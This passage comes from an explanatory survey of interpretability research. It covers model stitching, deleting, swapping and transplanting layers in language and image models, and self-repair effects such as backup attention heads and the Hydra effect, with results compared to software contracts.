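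A description with a separate clause for every input is a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a version of this for neural networks, in which each training input gets its own invented component that reproduces the network's output and is declared the only one in use for that input. This "explanation" would match the network perfectly on the training data, but it could be written without looking inside the network and would be useless on new inputs.

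A long description may still be accurate. If the network really has two mechanisms for one task, a description that includes only one is wrong. Wu and colleagues consider such redundancy a shortcoming of the model, since a person could handle all the templates with one method. They tested whether models trained to have mostly zero weights, which have smaller circuits, would merge the circuits for different templates. These circuits overlapped more as more weights became zero, but the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks grew by a similar amount, so they found no good evidence of merging.

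Clauses also have to work together. If one set of pieces explains the network on one input and another set explains it on a second, a network containing both sets should behave correctly on both inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the pieces a token doesn't need can be weakened or removed in any combination without changing the output. This requirement resembles a frame condition. It rules out the lookup table because a component invented for one input would disrupt the others.

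Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition only partly meets the requirement. When they searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces to remove, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the output bore no resemblance to the original. They think complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can combine many tiny, accidental effects that never matter in practice. They suggest requiring robustness only against the removals that someone studying or editing the model would realistically make, but they have no satisfying rule for how much is enough.

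## If layers of two different networks can be joined, do they share an interface?

A second trained network can also supply a substitute for a component, and then nobody has to describe the component first. Suppose engineers train two networks, A and B, separately. Model stitching joins the early layers of A to the late layers of B through a small map S, so that for an input x the joined network computes

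late_B(S(early_A(x))).

Training adjusts only S, with all the weights of A and B frozen. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the joined network's error minus B's own error. A penalty near zero means that B's late layers work about as well on A's activations as on B's. Two modules written to the same contract would be interchangeable in this way.

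The map is necessary because two networks rarely store the same information in the same coordinates. If A stores brightness in its first number and size in its second, while B does the reverse, the map S only has to swap them. When Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined two image classifiers without a map in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, the error rose above 99%.

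### How much may the map do?

If S could be any function, almost every pair of good networks would pass. S could contain a copy of A's late layers, compute the answer, and output an activation that B's late layers turn into that answer. Researchers therefore usually restrict S to affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector. In a transformer, S applies the same map to every token. If each token's activation has 768 numbers, the matrix has 589,824 entries, which is small compared with the number of parameters in a whole network but still leaves a lot of room for adjustment.

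To test whether the map S could make up for missing training, Bansal and colleagues joined the early layers of an untrained network, with random weights, to the late layers of a trained one. The penalty was high at later joints, so S could not make up for the missing training there, but it was low at the first few joints. A successful stitch near the input is therefore weak evidence of a shared interface, because random early layers do nearly as well.

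The result of a stitching experiment depends on the class of maps allowed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two networks can look different under a restrictive class and identical under a more flexible one.

### The case for shared representations

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching with AlexNet, an image classifier whose first five layers are convolutional, applying the same small filters at every position in the image. They replaced its early layers with those of three other networks and trained S on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's own error was 43%.

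| Joined after layer | Error if A learned from ImageNet | Error if A learned from ImageNet and scenes | Error if A learned from scenes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first two layers were nearly interchangeable whatever A had learned from, while the fifth was more specific to the task.

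Bansal and colleagues extended this to newer networks. The penalty at any joint was at most about 3 percentage points when A and B differed only in their random starting weights, and at most about 5 points when B had learned from labelled photographs and A had learned its features without labels. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. They took these results as evidence for what they called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

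*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compares the two main ways to train S. Direct matching makes the output of S as close as possible to the activations B would have computed from the same image. Task-loss matching adjusts S until the joined network gives the right final answers, whatever the activations at the joint look like. In terms of contracts, direct matching requires S to reproduce the output of the layers it replaces, while task-loss matching checks only the postcondition of the whole program.

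Task-loss matching worked much better than direct matching. On one standard architecture, the joined network reached nearly B's accuracy at most joints, and 80% of it at the worst. Direct matching did fairly well in many places but failed badly at several layers. When Csiszárik and colleagues started from the best direct match and then trained on the task, accuracy improved as the activations moved further from B's own. The distance had to grow, since training started from the closest match, but the gain in accuracy shows that B's late layers can do better on activations unlike the ones they learned from.

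*Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) joined layers at different depths and found that a late layer of A could stand in for any earlier layer of B. The researchers had expected a layer of A to fit only B's layers at a similar depth. If stitching detects a shared interface, this would mean that a network's first and last layers share one.

### Stitching noise into a working classifier

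Bansal and colleagues argued that two networks with very different internals would fail to stitch. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network on images whose correct label depended only on the colour, and another on images whose correct label depended only on the digit. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers and trained the stitching layer S on images in which each digit always had the same colour. At all five joints they tried, the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

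The colour network might have passed on the shape of the digit without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues joined a network trained on grey digits, which was 99.0% accurate, to one trained on plain coloured squares. They trained and tested S on the coloured squares alone, so the input contained no digits. The joined network was 100% accurate at every joint.

Next they removed A. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and made thousands of noisy copies of each. When S took these copies as input, a digit classifier's late layers again gave the right label at full accuracy. They repeated the test on a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which is 76.1% accurate on photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two joints, 96.6% at the third, and 100% at the last three.

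Two more experiments used real data. One joined the early layers of an ImageNet network to the late layers of a network that recognises ten kinds of bird by their song. When the joint was just before the final classifying layer, the joined network sorted photographs from ten categories with 88.4% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78.0% on birdsong. With the earliest joint, the joined network's accuracy was only 15.4%. In the other experiment, Smith and colleagues joined a digit network to itself and trained S to shift every label by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers.

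### Why clusters are enough

The explanation Smith and colleagues propose is that A's activations fall into well-separated clusters, one for each class, and S only needs to move each cluster to a place where B gives the desired answer. A small example shows how little this requires. Suppose A's activations have two numbers, with red images near (1, 0) and green images near (0, 1). B's late layers answer "zero" near (3, 1) and "one" near (1, 4). The map

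S(u, v) = (3u + v, u + 4v)

sends (1, 0) to (3, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 4). A slightly unusual red image at (0.9, 0.1) goes to (2.8, 1.3), which is still near the "zero" region. The joined network now classifies red as zero and green as one, although A and B have nothing in common except that each separates two classes.

The same construction works for ten classes. If no cluster centre is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send the ten centres to any ten points we choose. Ten random vectors with hundreds of entries almost always meet this condition. If we chose points that B produces for real images, the activations at the joint would resemble B's own. In the earlier layers of a convolutional network, S is more constrained because it must apply the same map at every position in the image.

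Smith and colleagues tested this explanation by increasing the noise around each random vector, and accuracy fell as the clusters spread and overlapped. Clustering probably also explains the result that puzzled Hernandez and colleagues, since a classifier's late layers tend to group images by class, and well-separated groups are easy to map to almost any target.

This can happen even when S isn't powerful, so limiting S to affine maps doesn't prevent it. Comparing the joined network's accuracy with B's own doesn't help either. Smith and colleagues found that joining the digit network to itself through a trained S made it more accurate, so S can improve accuracy even when there is nothing to translate.

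A failed stitch is hard to interpret too. Training may not have found a good map, or A may separate the classes poorly. When random noise replaced A, stitching failed at the first two ImageNet joints. Longer training might have fixed this, since Smith and colleagues trained every map for the same short time and did no tuning.

### Matching activations instead of answers

One response is to go back to direct matching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) tested both methods by joining layers within the same network and checking whether each layer came out as most similar to itself, as any measure of similarity should find. Each layer always did with direct matching, but with task-loss matching it did so 64% of the time in a convolutional network and 24% of the time in a small transformer for images.

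They also trained detectors to recognise the activations that each layer of B normally receives. In most cases the detector could completely separate these from the output of a map trained on the task. B's late layers were receiving inputs unlike any in training and still giving the right answers. So S broke the nearest thing these layers have to an assumption, and testing final accuracy didn't reveal it. When direct matching gave high similarity, by contrast, the activations looked normal.

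Direct matching is not a complete answer. When Balogh and Jelasity compared networks trained from different starting weights, it identified the corresponding layer 66% of the time in the convolutional networks but only 12% in the transformers, where guessing would give 8%. It can also mislead when both networks group the same images by class, because a map can match the groups closely even if A used colour to form them and B used shape.

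### Testing which differences a network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, look at what A's early layers ignore. Two images that produce the same activations are the same as far as anything after the joint can tell. If A and B share an interface in a strong sense, B should treat such images alike as well. The test works as follows:

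1. Take a training image x and run it through A's early layers.
2. Start a second image x′ as random noise, and adjust its pixels until A's early layers give almost the same activations for x′ as for x.
3. Train S on the adjusted images, using B's own response to each x′ as the target.
4. Test the joined network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its predictions agree with B's.

Suppose A recognises cats only by a coloured pixel added to every cat picture. Then x′ can be a field of noise with that pixel in it. B doesn't use the pixel and might classify x′ as a frog, so S would learn to turn A's activation for a cat into B's activation for a frog. The joined network would then give the wrong answer on a real cat picture. If A and B ignored the same features, B would respond to x′ as it does to x, and S would learn the usual map.

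Athanasiadis and colleagues ran this experiment with B trained on ordinary pictures and A trained on pictures with such pixels. Ordinary stitching gave high similarity in the deep layers, whether S learned from the answers or from the activations. Under the new test, agreement quickly fell to chance, but it stayed higher when A was B itself or a copy trained from different starting weights. The test doesn't work if S learns from the correct labels instead of B's responses, because the label of x′ is still "cat".

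They also retested robust networks, which are trained to withstand adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes). Balogh and Jelasity had earlier found these networks compatible with ordinary ones. The new test showed differences that ordinary stitching had missed, and showed that robust networks were more compatible with each other than with ordinary networks.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks are, so they judged their test by whether its results matched reasonable expectations. All their experiments used image classifiers. The versions of the test that best resisted accidental cues also tended to give lower similarity scores, so a low score may partly reflect a strict test.

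The method resembles causal scrubbing, except that A's own activations decide which inputs count as equivalent, so nobody has to propose a hypothesis.

### Small errors at the joint

Large pretrained image models differ from each other much more than the networks in these early experiments did. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined DINOv2, trained on images alone, to SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Both models have 24 layers. The paper used a small network with one hidden layer as S, which can compute functions that an affine map can't, and the task was to classify satellite images.

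They first trained S to match SigLIP2's activations at the joint. The distance there ended up on the order of 0.001, but the distance at the final layer was much larger, especially when the joint was near the input. The layers after the joint had magnified the mismatch. If each of 22 layers enlarged an error by 30%, for example, an error of 0.001 would grow to about 0.32.

Mai and colleagues then trained S so that the joined network's last-layer activations matched SigLIP2's. This greatly reduced the final error, but the distance at the joint barely changed. So two maps can be equally close to the target at the joint and lead to very different final errors, because later layers magnify errors in some directions more than in others. Under a guarantee that only limited the size of the error at the joint, the two maps would count as equal.

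With the joint after layer 2, the accuracies were:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 46.7% |
| SigLIP2 alone | 53.5% |
| Joined, S trained on the answers only | 25.1% |
| Joined, S trained to match at the joint | 49.4% |
| Joined, S trained to match the final features | 51.4% |
| Joined, S trained on the final features, then on the answers | 51.7% |

Matching the final features recovered nearly all of SigLIP2's accuracy, but it was only two points better than matching at the joint. Training on the answers alone failed, although it had been the better method for smaller networks. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to the long chain of frozen layers between the answers and S, which makes S hard to train from a random start.

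At later joints, the joined network was more accurate than either original, with 71.8% at layer 22. To test whether this was only because S had learned something about satellite images, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of map into DINOv2 alone and into SigLIP2 alone, at the same places, and trained it the same way. The joined networks beat these self-stitched versions at every joint, so part of the gain came from combining the two models.

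Joining layers is useful in systems that run two image models side by side. When Mai and colleagues let the models share 14 layers and kept nine separate, the system needed 40% more computation than one model and achieved 84% of the gain from running both in full.

### Language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. Within each family, the models had learned from the same data. They trained affine maps in both directions to match the activations of the other model, and also to undo each other. The table shows the loss on web text, where lower is better:

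| Family (smaller and larger model) | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller's early layers, larger's late layers | Larger's early layers, smaller's late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (70 and 160 million parameters) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 (small and medium) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to those of the original models, but none of the six joined models did better than the smaller model alone. The worst joined the early layers of the small Gemma model to the late layers of the large one. Its loss was 0.76 higher than the small model's, which means it typically gave the correct next token less than half the probability that the small model did.

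The maps lost less information than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues also took activations from the larger GPT-2 model, mapped them into the smaller model's stream and back, and continued in the larger model. The loss was 2.81, close to the larger model's original 2.77, so the smaller stream had carried nearly everything the larger model needed. But when the smaller model's late layers continued from the same mapped activations, the loss was 3.35, compared with 3.07 on the smaller model's own activations, because the information was not in a form those layers could use well.

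The maps can also carry individual features from one model to another. A sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder, rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. When Chen and colleagues moved sparse autoencoders from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, the transferred autoencoders left 21% to 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained, much more than an autoencoder trained on the larger model would. One reason is that a transferred autoencoder can represent only as many independent directions as the smaller model's stream has. Even so, starting from a transferred autoencoder reduced the computation needed to train a good one by 30 to 50% in the Pythia models.

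Adding a steering vector to a model's residual stream pushes the model towards some behaviour, in this case answering in a particular language. Vectors taken from the smaller Gemma model worked almost as well in the larger one for some languages and hardly at all for others.

### What crosses the joint

Almudévar and Ortega state that the smallest extra loss from stitching, across all allowed maps, equals the usable information about the answer that B's activations contain and A's lack. Information is usable if B's late layers can extract it with the help of such a map. If the extra loss is zero, A's activations contain all the information that B's late layers use for this task. B's activations may still be unable to replace A's. For example, a layer's input can always replace its output, with the layer itself as the map, but the output may have lost information that no map can restore. Two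 networks are therefore equivalent for a task only if maps that add no loss exist in both directions.

The words "for this task" also matter. Two networks that are equivalent for telling ten digits apart are also equivalent for telling odd digits from even ones, but the reverse does not necessarily hold. In the coloured-square experiment, the only information that crossed the joint was which of ten groups the input belonged to. B had learned to connect those groups with shapes, but its late layers no longer depended on that connection.

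A stitch meets the first of the four requirements of a contract, a boundary with a known number of values. It has no stated assumption about its inputs, and the detectors built by Balogh and Jelasity show that a network can succeed on inputs far outside the range we would have guessed. Its guarantee is an average accuracy on test data, for one pair of networks. Connecting ten networks to one another in every direction takes 90 maps. With a shared interface, each network would need at most one map into it and one out of it, or 20 in all, and an eleventh network would add at most two maps instead of 20.

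There is no frame condition either, because training A further can change its activations and make S obsolete, even if A's accuracy stays the same. Some researchers avoid S by exchanging layers within one network, where the coordinates already agree, or by fixing the interface before training.

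## Can layers be deleted, swapped or moved without breaking the network?

Any layer can at least run on the output of any other layer in the same transformer without a map between them, because they share the residual stream. In a network without a residual stream, a layer's output replaces its input, and the next layer has been trained only on that output.

Write g1(x) for what one layer adds to a stream x, and g2(x) for what the next layer adds. In the normal order, the stream ends as

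x + g1(x) + g2(x + g1(x)).

If the two layers are swapped, the stream ends as x + g2(x) + g1(x + g2(x)). This differs from the normal result only if what one layer adds depends on what the other has added. Suppose the stream starts as a single number, 10. The first layer always adds 1, and the second adds 20% of its input. The normal order gives 13.2 and the reverse order gives 13. Deleting the first layer gives 12, and deleting the second gives 11. After any of these changes, the next layer receives a number fairly close to the usual one.

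### Skipping, reversing and shuffling

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, without any retraining. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original predictions, and models with more layers lost less. The first layer was an exception, since deleting or moving it ruined the predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections lead training to build many shallow subnetworks whose combined outputs determine the answer, so losing one rarely matters.

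Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered many layers at once. They took the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and did one of five things:

- skipped them
- ran them in reverse order
- ran them in random order
- ran them in parallel on the same input and averaged the results
- replaced them all with copies of the centre layer

Running the middle layers in random order did the least damage, followed by reversing them, running them in parallel and skipping them. Replacing them with copies of the centre layer did by far the most, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing. A layer in the wrong place was more useful than no layer, so it could still process inputs unlike those it received in training. The copies failed, so the middle layers share a format but do different jobs. Nearly every change hurt performance most on maths word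 problems and science exam questions.

Repeating a block of layers can even improve accuracy if the repeat doesn't replace other layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) ran layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B a second time, straight after the first, and accuracy rose on exam questions from six subjects. The paper tested one model on one benchmark, and this block did best of those it tried, so part of the gain may be luck.

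### Replacement and interchange

Researchers often call two layers equivalent without saying how they would test it. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separates two tests. Replacement copies the weights of layer j into slot i, so layer j runs twice and layer i not at all. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run once. In the example above, interchange changes the result by 0.2, while replacement changes it by 1.2 in either direction (to 14.4 or 12).

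Garcia measures each change by the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, averaged over a set of prompts. For replacement, he tries both directions and keeps the larger average. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and therefore 276 pairs. On 100 prompts, 18 pairs had a replacement KL below 0.05 and 98 were below 0.10. Every pair that included the first or last layer was above 2.0. The most similar pairs were in the middle (counting the first layer as 0):

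| Layers | Mean KL | KL on the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.036 | 0.25 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.036 | 0.32 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.038 | 0.56 |
| 5 and 7 | 0.039 | 0.21 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.042 | 1.00 |

At a KL of 0.036, the altered model typically gives the tokens the original expects about 96% of their original probability. At 0.25 it gives them 78%, and at 1.00, 37%. Layers 4 and 6 look almost as interchangeable as layers 4 and 5 on average, but on one prompt the damage is four times as large. A contract has to cover the worst case, and the worst of 100 prompts is only a lower bound on that. Garcia uses the mean because nobody can compute the maximum over all inputs, and he notes that both measures rank the pairs in nearly the same order.

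The absolute values deserve some caution. For the same pairs, Garcia also reports the average over the two directions of replacement, which is 0.001 for layers 4 and 5. The average of two non-negative numbers can't be less than half of the larger one, so at least one of these columns must not match its description.

In the GPT-2 models, replacement and interchange give similar results. In the Pythia models, the results diverge during training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two KL values, averaged over pairs of neighbouring layers, grew from 0.034 before training to 0.403 at the end. In the 410-million-parameter model, it grew from 0.035 to 0.263. A few pairs account for most of this increase. At the end of training, the larger model's median gap was only 0.067, while its largest was 2.36. Training seems to make some layers hard to substitute for one another while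 leaving their order fairly unimportant.

### Which layers can go?

Engineers delete layers to make models smaller and faster, which is called pruning. Garcia used each measure to choose which layers to delete, taking one from each of the most similar pairs. The table shows how much perplexity rose on text from Wikipedia:

| Layers deleted | Qwen3-8B, chosen by interchange | Qwen3-8B, chosen by replacement | Llama-3.1-8B, chosen by interchange | Llama-3.1-8B, chosen by replacement |
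|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% | 85.0% | 84.7% |

Interchange was a much better guide for Qwen3-8B, but the choice made no difference for Llama-3.1-8B. Garcia links this to how well layers can replace each other. In Llama, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement KL below 0.05, whereas in Qwen none of the 102 pairs he tested was below 0.10.

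The comparison slightly favors interchange, because the Qwen figures for three and five layers come from a version that deletes only within one region of the network. Without that restriction, the increases were 15.3% and 55.1%. Choosing layers at random also worked surprisingly well. Deleting three random layers led to an increase of 17.2% for Qwen, far less than with the layers chosen by replacement, and 40.4% for Llama, about the same as with either measure.

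Garcia argues that if the order of two layers doesn't matter, each layer's contribution hardly depends on the other's, so deleting the weaker one should do little harm. But two independent contributions can both be essential. In a program, the commands x := x + 1 and y := y + 2 can run in either order, but deleting either one breaks any postcondition that requires both results. Garcia accepts that low interchange distance doesn't guarantee that a layer can be safely deleted, and relies on the experiments instead.

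### Layers from another version of the same model

Developers usually make a chatbot by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further on example conversations. The chatbot starts from the base model's weights, so layers from the two models can be joined without training a map between them, unlike layers from independently trained networks.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) joined such versions of Apertus, an open model with 32 layers. The task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote each German textbook summary. The score, d′, is 0 if the model's answers don't separate the two groups, positive if they tend to separate them correctly, and negative if they tend to reverse them.

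| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| base | base | +0.43 |
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| base | fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| fine-tuned | base | −0.50 |

The first eight layers determined the judgement, whichever version supplied the other 24. In OLMo 2, another 32-layer model, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the full effect of fine-tuning, but removing that effect required the first 16 base layers. All the joined models still produced fluent text.

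In the last row of the table, the joined model does worse than either original, which is a problem for predicting a joined model's performance from its parts. Laubrock points out that these judgements are close to chance, where small disturbances can reorder the texts. When he asked the joined models about simple facts instead, they almost always scored between the two originals or very close to them. Which layers produce the effect also depends on the judgement. Fine-tuning taught Apertus to judge negated statements, such as that a city is not in China, and this improvement depended mainly on layers 9 to 16.

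Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether late layers depend on the earlier layers they trained with. He ran a fine-tuned model's late layers on the output of either its own early layers or the base model's. At the first token where the two models disagreed, he measured how far the fine-tuned late layers shifted the scores towards the fine-tuned model's choice. Across five pairs of models, the shift was 2.44 after the fine-tuned early layers, which multiplies the odds of that choice over the base model's choice by about 11. After the base model's early layers, the shift was 0.76, which multiplies the odds by about two.

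These late layers behave as if they had an assumption that the base model's early layers don't satisfy. Late layers don't always depend on such an assumption, though. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the shift on maths prompts was 3.43 after the base model's early layers and 3.28 after OpenMath2's own.

Zhou then trained pairs of models to give identical answers in several formats. In each pair, one model received the format request in ordinary words and the other received it as an invented code. Both learned the task almost perfectly, but the model trained with codes depended more on its own early layers, by 5.56 on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B. Two models can therefore satisfy the same postcondition while their late layers have different preconditions, and testing the answers wouldn't reveal the difference.

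### Borrowing a skill

Swapping layers between versions of a model can also improve it. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, trained separate versions of Qwen3-8B to reason in six languages, then replaced layers 13 to 22 of the French version with those of the English one. The modified model still reasoned in French, and its average accuracy on five French benchmarks rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, close to the 75.0% of a version that answers in French but reasons in English.

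Lasbordes and colleagues chose these ten layers using the French benchmarks, so the other languages are a fairer test. The same layers closed 83% of the corresponding gap in German, 60% in Swahili and all of it in Spanish. In Chinese, about 60% of the reasoning switched to English partway through. A shorter block, layers 13 to 20, prevented this but closed only 27% of the gap. Blocks that extended past layer 22 also made the French version stop reasoning in French. The same ten layers taken from the German or Chinese version brought no improvement.

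Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, similarly tried to transfer safety training by swapping layers. They took the middle layers of a Llama-3.1-8B version trained on English safety examples and put them into versions trained for Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The swap reduced the share of the language versions' answers to harmful prompts that an automatic judge rated unsafe from 54% to 32%. In Swahili on Qwen3-8B, the unsafe rate went from 73% to 75%. The safety version's own rate there was 76%, so its layers had no improvement to pass on. The absolute rates are uncertain because a second judge rated far fewer answers unsafe, especially in Swahili.

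### Shared format or hidden damage?

Networks may tolerate these changes because the residual stream gives layers a common format, at least in the middle of the network. That would explain why shuffling layers does less damage than removing them and why joined versions write fluent text. Another explanation is redundancy. If many layers contribute a little to each prediction, removing one does a little damage, which will barely show in a test score averaged over mostly easy tokens.

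There is good evidence that removing even one layer can damage a network. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped each layer in turn, except the first and last. On average, this changed the most likely next token at 13% of positions in OLMo-2 7B and 27% in the 1B version. The ranking of layers by importance stayed fairly similar during training, but the size of each layer's effect shifted, so a measurement on one checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

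Average scores can hide this. Deleting one layer from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by only 2.5% in Garcia's experiment, and the model kept about 96% of its accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks. But it kept only 75% on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the exact last word of a passage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that deleting a single layer could sharply reduce performance on maths and programming while hardly affecting summarisation. The layers that caused these drops differed between models and tasks. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) looked at questions that a model could answer both freely and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the model often still chose the right answer from the list but no longer produced it without the list.

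Damage also grows faster than the number of deletions. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17%. Deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%. A contract should let us predict the effect of combining deletions, but we can't do that from tests of each deletion alone.

The two explanations are compatible. The middle layers share a format at their boundaries, but the experiments show no guarantee that still holds when one layer replaces another. Deleting a layer appears safe largely because of redundancy, though later layers may also change their output in ways that offset the loss.

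## Why do other components make up for a removed one?

When a component is removed, later components often change their output in a way that offsets part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 1 because a later component, B, now adds 2 more than before. Someone who ablated A would conclude that it contributes 1, but that number combines the loss of A with B's response. Someone who studied B only while A was working might conclude that B does nothing, which is false once A is removed. A correct description of either component therefore has to include the other.

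Ablating A changes B's input but not its weights, so B still computes the same function. The questions are then what that function is and whether its dependence on A is simple enough to write into a contract.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the first known case, in a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. On 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. Its raw score was on average 3.56 higher for the indirect object than for the subject, where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

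They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the right name. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others behaved differently, for example by attending to both names equally.

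Backup heads are hard to find by removing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by the effect of removing each from the intact model. This ranking scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is a random ranking and 1 puts every backup head at the top. Ranking the heads by how much this effect grew once the name movers were removed scored 0.94.

Self-repair also makes it harder to test a description. Keeping only the 26 heads and averaging out the rest gave a score difference within 0.46 of the full model's. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, so the less complete description looked better on this test. Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The simpler circuit did much worse than the full model, because the model had backups and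 the circuit didn't. But when they searched for the removals that produced the largest gap, even the 26-head circuit differed from the model by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference.

### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 and on prompts that aren't about names. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with seven billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts, then averaging the results. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer after the removal, which they called the Hydra effect.

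To measure it, they distinguished two quantities. The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the answer's score if every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. For example, suppose three layers contribute to the score of "baseball":

| | Intact | First layer removed |
|---|---|---|
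| First attention layer | +2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Late MLP | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Sum | +1.5 | +0.9 |

The direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6, so the later layers made up 1.4, or 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues measured about the same share in the middle of the real network. There, as in the table, part of the repair came from MLPs that normally lower the score of the most likely token and lowered it less after the removal.

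The later layers' response was close to linear. After ablations of layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. This suggests that they respond in proportion to what is missing.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and reward networks that tolerate this.

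### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of the negative name movers, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, counting from 0), does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again, because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

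They tested this description by deleting everything the head does that the description doesn't cover. What remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence on web text. That is unusually high for a description of a single component, though it leaves nearly a quarter of the effect unexplained.

The mechanism produces self-repair as a by-product. If an earlier component stops predicting "Mary", the head has less to suppress, so the score of "Mary" falls by less than expected. In the indirect-object task, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were removed.

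When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads, which account for much of the rest of the compensation, attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more, and both changes raise the right answer's score.

McDougall and colleagues could not identify what the backup heads respond to. They tested the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of the right name. Removing only that part had little effect on most backup heads, so those heads must respond to some other signal.

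### Self-repair on ordinary text

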